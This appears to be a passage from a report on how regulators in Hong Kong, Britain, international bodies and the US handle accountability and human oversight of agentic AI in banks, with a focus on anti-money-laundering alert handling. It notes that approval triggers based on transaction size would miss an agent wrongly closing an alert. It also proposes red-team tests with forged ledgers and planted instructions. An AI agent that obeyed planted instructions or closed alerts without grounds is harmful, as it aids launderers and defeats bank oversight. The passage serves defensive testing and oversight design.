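Supervisors have been clearest about responsibility. The HKMA says it stays with senior managers and boards when AI influences a decision, and that banks must be able to explain how they validate results and manage over-reliance on the system. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans to use existing rules to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing by AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The law firm Lewis Silkin concludes from a review the FCA published in July 2026 that firms should apply their existing duties to increasingly autonomous systems (*FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change in retail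 financial*, 2026). The FCA then issued guidance on 24 November. According to a compliance vendor's summary, Policy Authority's *AI Agent Governance*, firms need evidence that their controls work as well as a written policy.

Views on human review are less settled. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, called the expectations unclear and pointed out that constant human involvement can defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international standard setter, suggested in May 2026 that overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop.

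The FSB proposed 12 practices the following month, shaped partly by the limits of human review at scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. They include human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount, but they aren't binding, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). By October the FSB was calling for clear, risk-based triggers that make an agent seek approval, The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports. A trigger based only on transaction size would miss the closing of an alert, which is the decision that matters most to a launderer but moves no money. Banks would have to add certain alert closures to their own lists of high-risk actions.

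American banks have less specific guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on managing model risk in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used for AML. Banks must still legally report suspicious transactions, whatever tools they use to find them.

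The HKMA calls for annual scenario tests and continuous monitoring for changes in a model's performance. A bank could include forged ledgers and planted instructions in those tests, then leave some of the resulting wrongly closed cases in the audit pool to see whether its reviewers find them.
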